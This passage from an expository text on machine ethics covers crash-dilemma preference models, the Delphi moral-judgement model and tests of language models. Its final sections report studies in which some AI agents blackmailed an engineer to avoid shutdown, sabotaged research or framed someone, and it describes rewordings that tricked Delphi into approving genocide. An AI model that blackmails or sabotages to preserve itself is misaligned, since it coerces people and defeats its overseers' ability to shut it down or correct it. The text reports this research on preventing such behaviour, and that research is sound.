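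The German rule on uninvolved people, rule 9, conflicts more directly with what people did in the simulator. Faulhaber and colleagues found that most drivers went onto the pavement to save a larger group. They proposed their findings as a basis for software, while acknowledging that German law forbids placing a value on human life. In Nyholm and Smids's truck example, the passengers are taking part in traffic and the pedestrian is not, so rule 9 appears to forbid swerving onto the pavement, however many passengers that would save.

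The answer is less clear if the pedestrian would probably survive. Every car that passes a pavement puts the people on it at some small risk, so rule 9 can't forbid all such risks, but it doesn't define the point at which a risk becomes a sacrifice. In the earlier calculation, with a 10 percent chance of killing the pedestrian and a 40 percent chance of death for each of the five passengers, the car would swerve unless a death it caused counted at least 20 times as much as one it failed to prevent. A developer would therefore need to set the weight above 20 to keep the car in its lane, or below 20 if they thought the 10 percent risk was acceptable. The surveys didn't include a case like this, and the rule doesn't specify a weight.

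## Small models trained on people's verdicts

A program can use a large number of people's choices between crashes to estimate how much weight they give each consideration. Several research groups have done this with the Moral Machine's data. In 2026, another group used people's choices to train software that decides whether a car should swerve.

### Learning from choices between two outcomes

Most of these models use a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952, or a close relative of it. The model gives every outcome a score. If outcome A has the score s_A and outcome B has the score s_B, the probability that a person chooses A is

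P(A over B) = e^(s_A) / (e^(s_A) + e^(s_B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

Only the difference between the scores matters, as in Sütfeld and colleagues' model of drivers' choices. A 1-point lead makes the probability 73 percent, and a 3-point lead makes it 95 percent.

The score is usually a weighted sum of the outcome's features. Suppose a car can spare either three pedestrians crossing on a red light or one crossing on a green light. With invented weights of 0.6 for each person spared and −0.4 for a group crossing illegally, sparing the three scores 3 × 0.6 − 0.4 = 1.4 and sparing the one scores 0.6. The difference is 0.8, so the model predicts that 69 percent of people will spare the three.

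Now suppose a participant spares the one. The training program changes each weight in proportion to the probability the model gave to the other choice, here 0.69, and to the difference between the options on that feature. With a step size of 0.1, the weight for each person falls from 0.6 to 0.46, and the weight for crossing illegally falls from −0.4 to −0.47. The model would now predict that 61 percent of people will spare the three. After many such corrections, the weights settle at values that make the participants' choices as probable as possible.

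Like the Moral Machine's effect sizes, these scores can't serve directly as risk weights. They measure how predictably people choose one outcome over another, not how much better that outcome is. Nearly everyone might prefer a crash that kills 100 people to one that kills 101, and a model that scored each crash separately would then give them very different scores, although they are almost equally bad. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) gives a similar warning about kidney patients. If people choose a young patient over an old one with a probability of 0.9, it doesn't follow that treating the young patient is worth nine times as much to society.

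### A vote among 1.3 million models

Noothigattu and colleagues wanted to automate ethical decisions without waiting for philosophers to agree on principles. Their system lets models of individual people vote, and it works in four steps:

1. Collect choices between pairs of outcomes. They used 18,254,285 choices that 1,303,778 people had made in the Moral Machine, or about 14 per person.
2. Learn a model of each person's preferences. Each model has 23 weights. Twenty are for the types of character, and the others are for the total number of characters, whether they are passengers or pedestrians, and whether they are crossing legally.
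3. Average everyone's weights to produce a single summary model.
4. In a crash, score each option open to the car with the summary model and choose the highest.

A smaller example with three voters and invented weights shows the last two steps. The voters give each pedestrian spared weights of 1.0, 0.5 and 0.3, and each passenger spared weights of 0.4, 0.9 and 0.8. The averages are 0.6 for a pedestrian and 0.7 for a passenger. If the car can spare either two pedestrians or one passenger, the pedestrians score 1.2 and the passenger scores 0.7. The car therefore spares the pedestrians, although the third voter would have spared the passenger.

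The system averages the 1.3 million models before the car is on the road because there would be no time to run them all in an emergency. Noothigattu and colleagues intended it only for cases where the car can't avoid the dilemma and the law doesn't specify what to do.

To see how much the averaging loses, the researchers compared the summary model's choice with the winner of a vote among the individual models in 3,000 test dilemmas. The vote used the Borda count, which gives an option more points the higher each voter ranks it. The two methods agreed in 98.2 percent of dilemmas with two options and 95.1 percent of those with ten. The summary therefore closely matches the models it summarises, but these figures don't measure how well it matches what the 1.3 million people would have chosen.

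That depends on the second step. Noothigattu and colleagues could test it only on simulated voters, whose true preferences they knew. With 10 features and 30 comparisons per voter, the learned models picked the right winner from five options 84.3 percent of the time. With 20 features, accuracy fell to 74.6 percent. The real players gave about 14 answers each, and their models had 23 features, so many of the individual models must be poor. Noothigattu and colleagues expect much of the error to cancel out across so many people, though shared biases would remain.

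They also proved a theorem meant to spare developers from defending their choice of voting rule. It covers every rule that treats all voters alike and all options alike, and never penalises an option for moving up in someone's ranking. These rules include the Borda count and the ordinary rule that the option with the most first choices wins. If the votes follow the summary model, the option with the highest score wins or ties for first place under all of them.

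In the earlier problem of the wall, the cyclist and the pedestrian, three equal groups of voters had preferences that went round in a circle. The summary model removes the circle but doesn't resolve the disagreement. If each group gives 2 points to its first choice, 1 to its second and 0 to its last, every option averages 1 point, so the model treats the three as equally good. The theorem describes a population in which everybody has the same underlying scores and differs only by chance, so it doesn't apply to a public divided into camps. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (Fioravanti, Rahwan and Tohmé, 2022) extends the result to two weaker ways of defining when one option beats another, but the extension also requires the population's preferences to fit together without such circles.

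### What averaging does to minorities

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, examined what happens when the public divides into camps. They imagined a majority and a minority, with everyone in each group sharing the same weights, and calculated how often the averaged model would side with the minority when the two groups disagreed. The minority always won less than its proportional share, and it won less often the more the groups disagreed. By their formula, a minority of 30 percent that disagrees with the majority on half of all pairs of outcomes wins 26 percent of the disputed cases. If the groups disagree on five pairs in six, it wins only 13 percent.

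Averaging also gives people a reason to exaggerate. People who slightly prefer to protect pedestrians can pull the average further their way by answering as if nothing else mattered. Feffer and colleagues found that whenever the two groups reach a point where neither could gain by changing its answers, the majority gets its way in every disputed case. Players of an online game had little reason to answer strategically, but they would have a reason if a carmaker announced that their answers would determine how its cars behave in a crash.

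One alternative is to keep the models separate and give each group its share of the decisions over time. Chandak, Goel and Peters (2023), in *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*, tested this on the Moral Machine data. They judged 13 answers too few to model a person accurately, so they trained one model for each of 197 countries and had the countries vote on 100 dilemmas designed to divide them. For comparison, they trained a single model on equal numbers of answers from every country. In 84 percent of the dilemmas, it chose the option that the most countries preferred. Proportional voting rules spread satisfaction among the countries much more evenly.

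Proportional voting is easier to defend for hiring staff or planning budgets than for deciding crashes. If a group with 30 percent of the votes decides about 30 percent of the crashes, two identical crashes could end differently because different groups decided them. This may be fair to the voters, but the person the car hits could reasonably complain. Chandak and colleagues do not recommend using their results to automate moral decisions.

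*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) proposes that society decide which options are acceptable instead of picking a single winner. In one of its methods, a quarter of the voters can block an option if they all find it unacceptable and all prefer the same alternatives to it, which must make up more than three quarters of those available. Another process then chooses among the remaining options. The German rules similarly forbid certain grounds for a decision and leave the rest open.

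These methods can produce different behaviour from the same answers. Before any of them can run, a developer has to decide how much power a majority should have over a minority, and collecting more verdicts about crashes won't settle that.

### Predicting individual choices

In *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018) tried to predict what a person would choose from very few of that person's answers. Their hierarchical Bayesian model assumes that each person's weights vary around the average of a group, such as a country. The estimate for someone who has answered only a few questions stays close to that average, and moves away from it as they answer more. The researchers also replaced the game's characters with more general features, such as being young, female or a doctor, so that an answer about a girl would help predict an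 answer about a boy.

The model used each player's first eight answers to predict the remaining five, in a test on 130,000 choices by 10,000 players. Its accuracy rose steadily as the number of players grew from 4 to 128. A version that treated each player as unrelated to the others did not improve. In a separate sample of 22,451 choices by Americans, players took longer over the dilemmas the model rated as close to 50–50, which suggests it had identified the ones people find hard.

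A model like this depends on its assumptions about how people vary. *Modeling of moral decisions with deep learning* (Wiedeman, Wang and Kruger, 2020) compared such a model with neural networks on simulated populations and found that the networks did better when those assumptions were wrong. But it is hard to find out what a network has learned, so *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) used a network to improve a model that people could read.

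Their readable model used the Bradley-Terry formula, with a value for each type of character and penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally. They trained it and a neural network on 12,478,340 choices between two groups of pedestrians, holding back a fifth of the data for testing. The readable model predicted 76.3 percent of the test choices and the network 77.4 percent. They then looked for dilemmas in which the network did much better. In one, the car had to hit either a pregnant woman crossing illegally or a cat crossing legally. About 78 percent of players spared the woman, but the readable model predicted 41 percent, because its penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally outweighed the extra value it gave the woman over the cat. Adding a general preference for humans over animals and five similar principles raised the readable model's accuracy to 77.1 percent.

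Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, took this further with 15,226,477 choices:

| Model | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Penalties for swerving and crossing illegally only | 63.0 percent |
| A value for each type of character only | 71.9 percent |
| Both | 75.6 percent |
| Both, plus principles found with the network's help | 76.8 percent |
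| Neural network | 76.8 percent |
| Most common answer to each dilemma | 80.4 percent |

The last row is an upper limit on accuracy. Players disagreed about the same dilemmas, so even someone who knew the most common answer to each would be wrong about a fifth of the choices. The real limit is probably a little lower, because the most common answers were taken from the same data being predicted. The best models are therefore close to the highest accuracy possible without knowing who was playing.

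The network's predictions were sometimes more reliable than the data. In one dilemma, 99.4 percent of 649 recorded answers were to kill four people to save a dog and three cats. In 44 very similar dilemmas, the figure was between 11 and 26 percent. The network, trained on all of these dilemmas, predicted 17 percent for the first, which is far more believable. This supports the argument from machine learning, because a model that generalises can correct some of the errors in its training examples.

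A model trained on people's verdicts won't correct errors that the verdicts share. When there was no crossing signal, players of the Moral Machine game tended to treat men and large people in the car's path almost as if they were crossing illegally, but gave women and athletes the benefit of the doubt. Agrawal and colleagues confirmed this in a new experiment, and suggest that people interpret an unclear situation in favour of those they already want to save. Few people would defend this bias on reflection. A network trained on the game would reproduce it without anyone noticing, but in a readable model a developer can find the weight responsible and remove it.

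### The Ethical Decision Head

The models described so far predict or combine choices. In *The Ethical Decision Head*, Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026) used people's choices to train an agent that acts. The agent would take over from a self-driving car's normal planner when braking could no longer prevent a collision. It would then stay on course, swerve left or swerve right.

Mbrice and colleagues wrote 200 scenarios and described each one to the software as a list of 40 numbers, including the car's speed, the number of passengers, and the number of pedestrians in each direction. They used 160 scenarios for training and 40 for testing. The car made one decision per scenario, with no simulated driving. The correct answers came from a written codebook. In the condition they call utilitarian, the correct action was the one that harmed the fewest pedestrians. That meant staying on course in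 60 scenarios, swerving left in 100 and swerving right in 40.

Two people recruited from a college population picked the more ethical response in each pair they were shown. Neither had studied utilitarian or Kantian ethics. A reward model learned from their choices using the Bradley-Terry formula. The agent then practised on the scenarios for two million steps. After each action, it received a reward weighted 30 percent on fixed safety rules and 70 percent on the reward model's score. The training method, proximal policy optimisation, makes an action more likely if it earned more than expected, and limits how much the agent's behaviour can change in one update. In the test, the agent always took the action to which it assigned the highest probability.

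The agent trained this way matched the codebook in 17 of the 40 test scenarios (42.5 percent). When Mbrice and colleagues removed the human feedback and trained the agent directly on a written reward, its accuracy peaked at 90.3 percent. The two figures are not quite comparable, because a peak is the highest accuracy reached during training. The 90.3 percent is also probably an average over part of the run, since it is not a whole number of scenarios out of 40, 160 or 200. But the gap is much too large for these differences to explain.

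A score of 42.5 percent is poor, because software that always swerved left would match half of the 200 labels. In a second condition, called Kantian, the correct answer was to stay on course in all 200 scenarios, and the agent learned to do so. Mbrice and colleagues rightly treat this only as a check that their training software works. It is a weak check, because learning to give one constant answer is much easier than learning when to give each of three. The name "Kantian" also doesn't fit well, because the rule against using people as a means permits turning the trolley onto the side track, so it doesn't require a car to stay on course whatever lies ahead.

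### Omission bias or a faulty reward model

Mbrice and colleagues think the utilitarian agent failed because it learned too well from raters who preferred inaction or self-sacrifice to redirecting harm, even when redirecting it would have hurt fewer people. They connect this preference with omission bias, the tendency to judge harm caused by acting as worse than equal harm caused by not acting, and conclude that the agent learned "human ethics as humans practice it".

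Omission bias is well documented, and the larger data sets show traces of it. The models that Agrawal and colleagues trained learned a penalty for swerving. But players of the Moral Machine had only a slight preference for staying on course and a strong one for saving more people. These two raters were unusual if they gave inaction more weight than the number of deaths.

The agent's mistakes don't fit the explanation well either. It never swerved left in any of the 200 scenarios, but it did swerve right, and someone with omission bias should be reluctant to swerve in either direction. If the 40 test scenarios had the same mix of correct answers as the full set, 12 called for staying on course, 20 for swerving left and 8 for swerving right. An agent would then have scored 12 by always staying on course, and at most 20 if it never swerved left. This one scored 17, so on that assumption it usually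 chose the action that harmed the fewest pedestrians except when that action was to swerve left.

Mbrice and colleagues also report that the agent departed from minimising casualties in about half of the scenarios, and present this as self-sacrifice. But swerving left was the correct answer in exactly half, so any agent that never swerves left will get that half wrong, whatever the reason.

The rival explanation is that two raters gave the reward model too little to learn from, so it learned accidents in their answers as if they were a real preference. Mbrice and colleagues report some of the evidence for this. During training, the reward model's scores levelled off while the agent's performance on the written objective kept worsening. They describe this as overfitting to noise in the raters' preferences, which means learning details of the training examples that don't hold more generally.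 They had already reduced how often they updated the reward model to limit overfitting.

A small error in the reward model could be enough to eliminate an action. Suppose the raters' answers made staying on course look better than swerving left 55 percent of the time. The Bradley-Terry formula turns this into a lead of 0.2 points. An agent that is trained to earn the highest score, and that always takes its most probable action in the test, can then end up staying on course every time. The same thing can happen when the 55 to 45 split reflects a real preference, so this is a problem for anyone who trains a car on verdicts about which people disagree.

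Comparing the two versions of the agent doesn't show which of these explanations is right, because Mbrice and colleagues removed the raters' opinions and the reward model together, and either could have caused the failure. A better experiment would keep the reward model but replace the raters with a program that always prefers the action with fewer casualties. If the new agent still didn't swerve left, the training method would be at fault. If it did swerve, adding more human raters would show whether the bias returned. A simpler check would be to count how often the two raters preferred inaction, but Mbrice and colleagues report neither this count nor the number of pairs the raters compared.

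On the present evidence, a faulty reward model is the better explanation because it accounts for the difference between left and right and fits the signs of overfitting. The raters may still have disliked swerving left, perhaps because they feared oncoming traffic, but that would be a judgement about danger, not omission bias. Mbrice and colleagues accept that their finding concerns only these two people and that a larger group might produce a different result.

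### Learned verdicts and chosen targets

These studies partly support the argument from machine learning. A formula with a few dozen weights can predict most people's answers to dilemmas it was not trained on, without a theory that explains those answers. However, the test dilemmas came from the same game as the training dilemmas, and none of the studies tested whether a model trained on the game would give acceptable answers about a real road.

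The Ethical Decision Head also shows how much a model's choices depend on its training target. With the same scenarios and type of network, changing the source of the reward changed which way the car swerved. We would expect this from the objection to relying on machine learning, even if a badly trained reward model caused part of the change.

The agent's score of 90.3 percent with the written reward is less impressive than it looks, because the software's input already included the number of pedestrians in each direction. A few lines of ordinary code could have compared the three numbers and matched every label, apart from any ties. Developers have little reason to train a network to approximate a correct answer they can write down this easily. Learning is most useful when nobody can write the answer down, but developers then have no codebook to score the result against, so they usually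 measure its agreement with people instead.

Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) point out that "values" can mean either what people prefer or ethical principles that someone could reasonably defend. A model's agreement with people is evidence only of what they prefer, as LaCroix argued about benchmarks. Even if a model perfectly predicted how often players would save a doctor before a homeless man, its developers would still have to decide whether a car should favour the doctor.

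## Ethical judgement in large language models

A large language model is a neural network that developers train to predict words in vast amounts of text, and usually train further on examples and people's preferences. It can respond to almost any situation described in ordinary words, whereas the small models trained on crash choices can use only the features their builders selected, such as the number of pedestrians. Language models therefore allow a much broader test of whether judgement learned from examples carries over to unfamiliar cases.

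### Delphi

Delphi was the first large attempt to train a language model to make moral judgements. The Allen Institute for AI (AI2) put it online in October 2021, and it received millions of inputs in its first few weeks, according to AI2 (2021). Visitors could type a question, a statement or an action, such as mowing the lawn at 3 a.m., and Delphi replied with a short verdict like "it's okay" or "it's wrong".

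AI2's researchers began with a language model that had 11 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and was already trained on common-sense questions. They then trained it on 1.7 million moral judgements. The original paper, *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), explains that these came from existing collections in which crowdworkers, people paid for small online tasks, had judged everyday situations. Some of the situations came from two Reddit forums where people confess things or ask whether they behaved badly. The Verge's *The AI oracle of Delphi uses the problems of Reddit* (2021) points out that the verdicts came from the crowdworkers, not from Reddit, and that the workers had to apply what they took to be the moral norms of the United States.

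Delphi's builders published a fuller account four years later, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025). They trace the method to John Rawls's 1951 proposal to collect many people's judgements of particular cases and look for patterns in them. They preferred this bottom-up design partly because it reduced the influence of their own values, though they accept that some value-laden choices were inevitable.

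On examples held back from training, Delphi's verdicts agreed with crowdworkers' 92.8 percent of the time. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 60.2 percent and the later GPT-4 scored 79.5 percent. The comparison favours Delphi, because it was trained on examples of crowdworkers' verdicts from the same collections, while the OpenAI models were tested without any. GPT-3's score rose to 82.8 percent when the researchers put some examples in its prompt.

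Delphi needed few examples to learn most of this. With 0.1 percent of the training set, fewer than 2,000 judgements, it reached 86.9 percent. The kind of example also mattered. Jiang and colleagues compared a set of simple actions, such as "speaking", with a set one seventh the size that also included detailed ones, such as "speaking loudly in a library". The smaller, mixed set produced the better model, at 89.7 percent against 87.1. This fits the earlier point that a few trolley cases that show how a detail matters can be more useful than many easy cases.

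Delphi's verdicts also changed with context, as particularists think moral judgements should. It rated killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. Jiang and colleagues wrote 259 situations that added such details to a simple action. Delphi's verdicts always shifted in the same direction as people's, and agreement was 74.5 percent when the size of the shift counted too. No one had written a rule about bears or children, so these results support the argument from machine learning.

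### How Delphi failed

Visitors soon found cases that Delphi handled badly. The psychologist Joseph Austerweil asked whether he should kill one person to save another, and Delphi answered no. It answered that he should kill one person to save 100 others, but not to save 101, as The Japan Times (2021) reported.

No plausible moral view fits Delphi's answers. Someone might think that killing one person to save others is always wrong, or that it becomes right above some number of lives saved, but saving one more life can't make it wrong again. We can therefore tell that Delphi made a mistake without knowing the right number, or whether there is one.

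A model with a high average score can still make many mistakes like this. If Delphi's errors were independent, its 92.8 percent accuracy would give it only a 47 percent chance of judging all ten variations on a dilemma correctly. The errors are probably not independent, but a test that includes each situation only once can't show how often Delphi's answers contradict each other.

CleanTechnica's *Put This AI Ethics Bot To The Test* (2021) tested Delphi on cases involving cars. Delphi rated it wrong to run over one person to save five, or to run over a killer to protect the killer's victims. After 10 or 15 more attempts, the reviewer found a simpler wording that Delphi accepted. This was one person's informal test, but it shows why a single answer to a trolley case reveals little. The verdict may depend more on the phrase "running a person over" than on who lives and dies.

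The Verge found wordings that could change almost any verdict. Adding "if it makes everyone happy" produced approval of anything, including genocide, while adding "without apologizing" changed the verdict on making pancakes to rude. The cause is probably the same as in Guarini's experiment with Jack and Jill. In the training examples, making people happy usually went with approval and failing to apologise with blame, so a model could score well by relying on the phrases alone.

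Delphi also rated a white supremacist slogan favourably. Within days, a disclaimer appeared on its website, and visitors soon had to tick three boxes accepting terms of use before asking a question, according to Carnegie Council.

### Repairing Delphi with principles

Jiang and colleagues later measured this kind of bias by combining 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 groups of people to make 8,094 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi disagreed with 1.3 percent of the statements overall, but with about 6 percent of those about groups defined by wealth or class, including poor and homeless people. When the researchers changed "have the right" to "should have the right", overall disagreement fell to 0.2 percent. Some of the apparent bias may therefore have arisen because Delphi treated the original statements as descriptions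 of the world, where poor people's rights often go unprotected.

The researchers tried two repairs. In one, they had crowdworkers correct Delphi's bad answers to a set of 78,131 visitors' questions, many of which were about race, gender and other identities. Training on these corrections roughly halved Delphi's disagreement with the statements about rights, to 0.7 percent for the original wording and 0.1 percent for the wording with "should".

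The other repair combined Delphi with ten moral principles, such as "do not kill", taken from the philosopher Bernard Gert. It works in four steps:

1. The program rewrites the action in several ways and splits it into parts. "Shooting a bear to save your child" becomes "shooting a bear" and "save your child".
2. It collects Delphi's verdict on each version and each part, and adds the verdicts that the principles imply.
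3. It marks the pairs of verdicts that contradict each other.
4. It looks for the most consistent set of verdicts and uses that set to judge the original action.

In one example, the program counted achieving a greater good as positive but genocide and killing as negative, and its verdict on "mass genocide for greater good" was negative. This version was 3.7 percent more accurate than Delphi on morally charged questions that visitors had used to trick Delphi, and 2.0 percent less accurate on ordinary ones. Researchers could also trace a verdict to the part or principle responsible.

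This improvement is modest, but it matters here because it came from a conclusion that Rawls had also reached, that judgements about cases were not enough and that principles of justice should correct them. Delphi's builders came to this view after seeing the errors that their crowdworkers shared. Someone then had to choose which questions to correct and which principles to add, so the repaired versions depended more on decisions made in advance than the original did.

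No version of Delphi was meant to replace moral thinking. Jiang and colleagues describe it as unfit to guide people's everyday decisions, and Talat and colleagues had argued in *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) that such a model can only mimic the people who supplied its judgements. Those people were mostly educated, white and American. Delphi rated eating with the left hand in India as normal, for example, although many people there consider it unclean.

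### Larger models and the average person

Today's chatbots learn from far more text than Delphi did. Thilo Hagendorff, a computer scientist at the University of Stuttgart, told Scientific American that the chatbots' moral reasoning is "way better" than an average person's. Testing that opinion would require an agreed measure of good moral reasoning. It is easier to measure how closely the chatbots' choices resemble people's.

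*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) tested 75 configurations of language models, ranging from 0.27 billion to 1,000 billion parameters. Some were the same model with different settings. Most configurations judged 10,000 crash scenarios modelled on the Moral Machine game. Those that write out extended reasoning before answering judged 5,000 because they take longer.

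For each model, Takemoto calculated the effect of the game's nine factors, such as age and the number of lives, in the way that Awad and colleagues had done for people. The distance between a model and the average of the human players was then

D = √[(m₁ − h₁)² + (m₂ − h₂)² + … + (m₉ − h₉)²]

where m₁ is the effect of the first factor on the model's choices, h₁ is its effect on people's choices, and so on. A model with the same nine effects as the players would have a distance of 0.

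Larger models were closer to the players. The distance was roughly proportional to

S^(−0.10)

where S is the number of parameters. Making a model ten times larger multiplies the distance by 10^(−0.10), or about 0.79, which is a reduction of 21 percent. Halving the distance takes a model about 1,000 times larger. Size accounted for half of the variation between the models, so two models of the same size could still differ a good deal, especially if they were small.

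Extended reasoning also brought models closer to the players, especially small models. Takemoto's fitted equation implies that it reduces the distance by about 30 percent for a model with one billion parameters, but by almost nothing for one with 500 billion. Newer models were no closer than older ones after Takemoto adjusted for size and reasoning. But 95 percent of the models came out in 2024 or 2025, too short a period to rule out an effect of better training methods.

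The exact exponent is less certain than it looks, because OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, don't publish their models' sizes, and Takemoto used other researchers' estimates. Larger models also tend to get more computing power and better training, so the results don't prove that size itself made the difference. The general trend is more certain, because it also appeared within the main families of models whose sizes are public.

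### Why closeness to the average is not correctness

Takemoto's results show that a model can learn people's moral preferences without training aimed at crash dilemmas. They don't show that larger models make better moral judgements, because Takemoto's measure compares models with the average choice in the Moral Machine. That average includes a preference for people of high social status, which players would probably not want in a real car, yet a model without that preference scores worse.

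The distance can be misleading. Suppose one model matches the players exactly on eight factors but gives no weight to age. Age had an effect of 0.49 on the players' choices, so this model's distance is 0.49. A second model that is off by 0.16 on all nine factors has a distance of √(9 × 0.16²) = 0.48, so it counts as slightly closer to human preferences. Yet the first model complies with Germany's ban on distinguishing between people by age, while the second may sacrifice people for pets too readily.

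The measure also weights errors on every factor equally, though a developer would probably worry more about a model that undervalued human life compared with a dog's than about one with a slightly weak preference for staying on course. Because the measure compares averages, it can also miss contradictions. A model could favour the young as often as the players did while reversing its choice whenever someone reworded the question.

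Takemoto acknowledges that closeness to these preferences is not a universal moral standard, that the players were mostly from Western countries, and that nobody has yet shown that a smaller distance leads to better judgement in practice. Anyone who wants a model to depart from the players' choices when those choices are wrong needs a different target.

### Training a model on a chosen theory

Researchers can also train a model on a moral theory instead of popular opinion. Jiang and colleagues found that 100 examples per theory were enough to improve Delphi's predictions of what utilitarianism, duty-based ethics and other approaches would recommend. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (Lu, Dhanda and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such training would also affect answers about a subject that the examples never mentioned.

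They trained two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o on an economic game. One player decides whether to cooperate or defect, and the other sees that move before deciding. In one example, both players get 81 points if they both cooperate and 38 if they both defect. A player who defects against someone who cooperates gets 90 and leaves the other with 34. One version, the self-interested agent, learned to choose whatever earned it the most points. The other, the moral agent, learned to maximise

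(1 − κ) × own expected points + κ × own expected points if both players used the same strategy

where κ is the weight given to morality, set at 0.5. The second part comes from Kant's idea that people should act only in ways they could want everyone to act.

The two agents act differently when the other player has cooperated first. Lu and colleagues assumed fairly uncooperative opponents, based on how people had played in an earlier experiment. Against these opponents, an agent that is equally likely to move first or second expects 49.7 points if it plans to return cooperation and 51.2 if it plans to exploit it. The self-interested agent therefore exploits cooperation. But two players who return cooperation each get 81 points, while two who exploit it average only 62. The moral agent's formula gives 65.3 for returning cooperation and 56.6 for exploiting it, so the moral agent returns cooperation.

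Lu and colleagues trained each version on only 400 examples, which included the calculations as well as the answers. They then gave both versions and the original GPT-4o questions from Bonnefon and colleagues' surveys about self-driving cars. They asked each model every set of questions 200 times. When a car could either kill its passenger or kill ten pedestrians, all three models answered every time that sacrificing the passenger was the moral choice. Between 74 and 79 percent of people agreed.

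The versions differed when Lu and colleagues asked how likely they would be to buy each kind of car, on a scale from 0 to 100. This time 20 pedestrians were at risk, and the buyer would be riding with either a relative or a coworker:

| Who answered | Life-saving car, with relative | Life-saving car, with coworker | Protective car, with relative | Protective car, with coworker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
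| People | 27 | 37 | 46 | 41 |
| Original GPT-4o | 66 | 71 | 14 | 21 |
| Self-interested agent | 20 | 88 | 0 | 1 |
| Moral agent | 66 | 67 | 7 | 2 |

The life-saving car sacrifices its passengers to save more people, and the protective car never does. The moral agent's answers barely depended on who was in the car, while the self-interested agent expressed far less interest in the life-saving car when a relative was at risk. Both agents had been trained only on a game about points, so the training evidently affected answers far outside that game.

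But it is doubtful that the agents learned the intended theories. A self-interested buyer should want the protective car, but the self-interested agent had almost no interest in it. Its answers about the life-saving car with a relative on board were also erratic, with the average and spread we would see if it had answered 100 in a fifth of the sessions and 0 in the rest. The moral agent was slightly more even-handed about the life-saving car than the original GPT-4o, but otherwise hardly differed from it. A language model also faces no consequences for what it says about buying a car.

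The results are more useful as a warning about testing. Someone who asked the three versions only what was moral would have concluded that they had identical values. Their differences appeared only when they were asked about a relative, just as the difference between the numbers rule and the means rule appeared only in the footbridge case.

### Bias against acting

Cheung and colleagues reported in 2025 that language models show an amplified omission bias, favouring inaction over action more strongly than people do. If so, these models exaggerate a questionable human tendency, and people who ask one whether to intervene in an emergency might get worse advice than they would from a neighbour.

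The size of the bias must depend on the case, because every version of GPT-4o in Lu and colleagues' test approved of swerving. Swerving in that test would save ten people and kill one, a passenger in the car, so the reasons to act were unusually strong. A closer choice, such as two lives against one pedestrian on the pavement, would better test whether a model is reluctant to intervene.

Foot's account of duties and German rule 9 can both justify a preference for inaction, so not every such preference is a bias. To call a model biased, one has to show that its preference depends on something irrelevant, such as whether the question describes the same choice as "swerving" or "not staying in lane".

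### From advice to action

A model can give good answers about ethics and still behave badly when it has a task to carry out. Anthropic's researchers gave models from several companies fictional dilemmas in which the model was an agent that could take actions such as sending emails. Some models blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried different kinds of training to prevent this and measured how often the model misbehaved in three situations, where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

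Researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI refusing to misbehave in very similar situations. They then gave the model extra instructions about honesty, respect for rules and deference to people, so that its refusals would discuss ethics more. They removed these instructions before training on the responses.

They also tried examples in which the AI faced no dilemma at all. Instead, a user asked for advice about one, such as whether to break a rule to reach a reasonable goal. Claude drafted a reply and then rewrote it to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's written statement of how Claude should behave and why. The results were very different:

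| Training examples | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|
| None added | 22 percent |
| Refusals in similar situations | 15 percent |
| Refusals that discuss the ethical reasons | 3 percent |
| About three times as many refusals with reasons | 1 percent |
| Advice to users about their dilemmas | about 1 percent |
| The same advice without the final rewriting | 19 percent |

The advice worked as well as the largest set of refusals while using about 1/28 of the text. It also generalised better, producing the best overall result in a broader automated assessment of the model's behaviour.

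This is the best evidence so far on whether a machine trained with the help of principles does better than one trained on verdicts alone, a question the objection to machine learning left open. Training on plain refusals achieved little, even though they were correct verdicts on almost the same cases as the test. Adding reasons helped a great deal, and most of the benefit of the advice disappeared when the researchers left out the step that compared it with written principles.

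The comparison is imperfect because the extra instructions encouraged the model to explain itself but also favoured particular values, including deference to human decisions. A model that had only become more deferential would also blackmail fewer people. Kutasov and colleagues admit that they don't fully understand why several of their methods work. The principles are also much less contested than those in the trolley literature, since almost everyone already agrees that blackmail is wrong. The experiment supports writing down principles and the reasons for them before training, but it doesn't show that a model would benefit from a theory of why the footbridge case differs from the switch case.

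Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on made-up stories about AIs that behave well. This training reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 percent to 19 percent, although the stories weren't about blackmail. The researchers think the original misbehaviour came from gaps in safety training, which had consisted mostly of ordinary conversations, so models in unfamiliar situations relied on earlier training text, including science fiction about dangerous AIs. In one test, models misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

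In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about how they should behave before training them on examples of good behaviour. Two models trained on identical examples could adopt different values if their documents differed. Like the starting value in the simple model of the switch and the footbridge, the documents determined what a model learned when the examples fitted more than one set of values, but here developers had chosen them deliberately.

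### When good judgement fails to carry over

A model can do well on a test and still fail to generalise. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on situations similar to the blackmail test, and its rate of blackmail fell almost to zero. But in situations very different from those it was trained on, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the newer kind of training instead. Developers who looked only at the blackmail test would have had no reason to prefer Opus.

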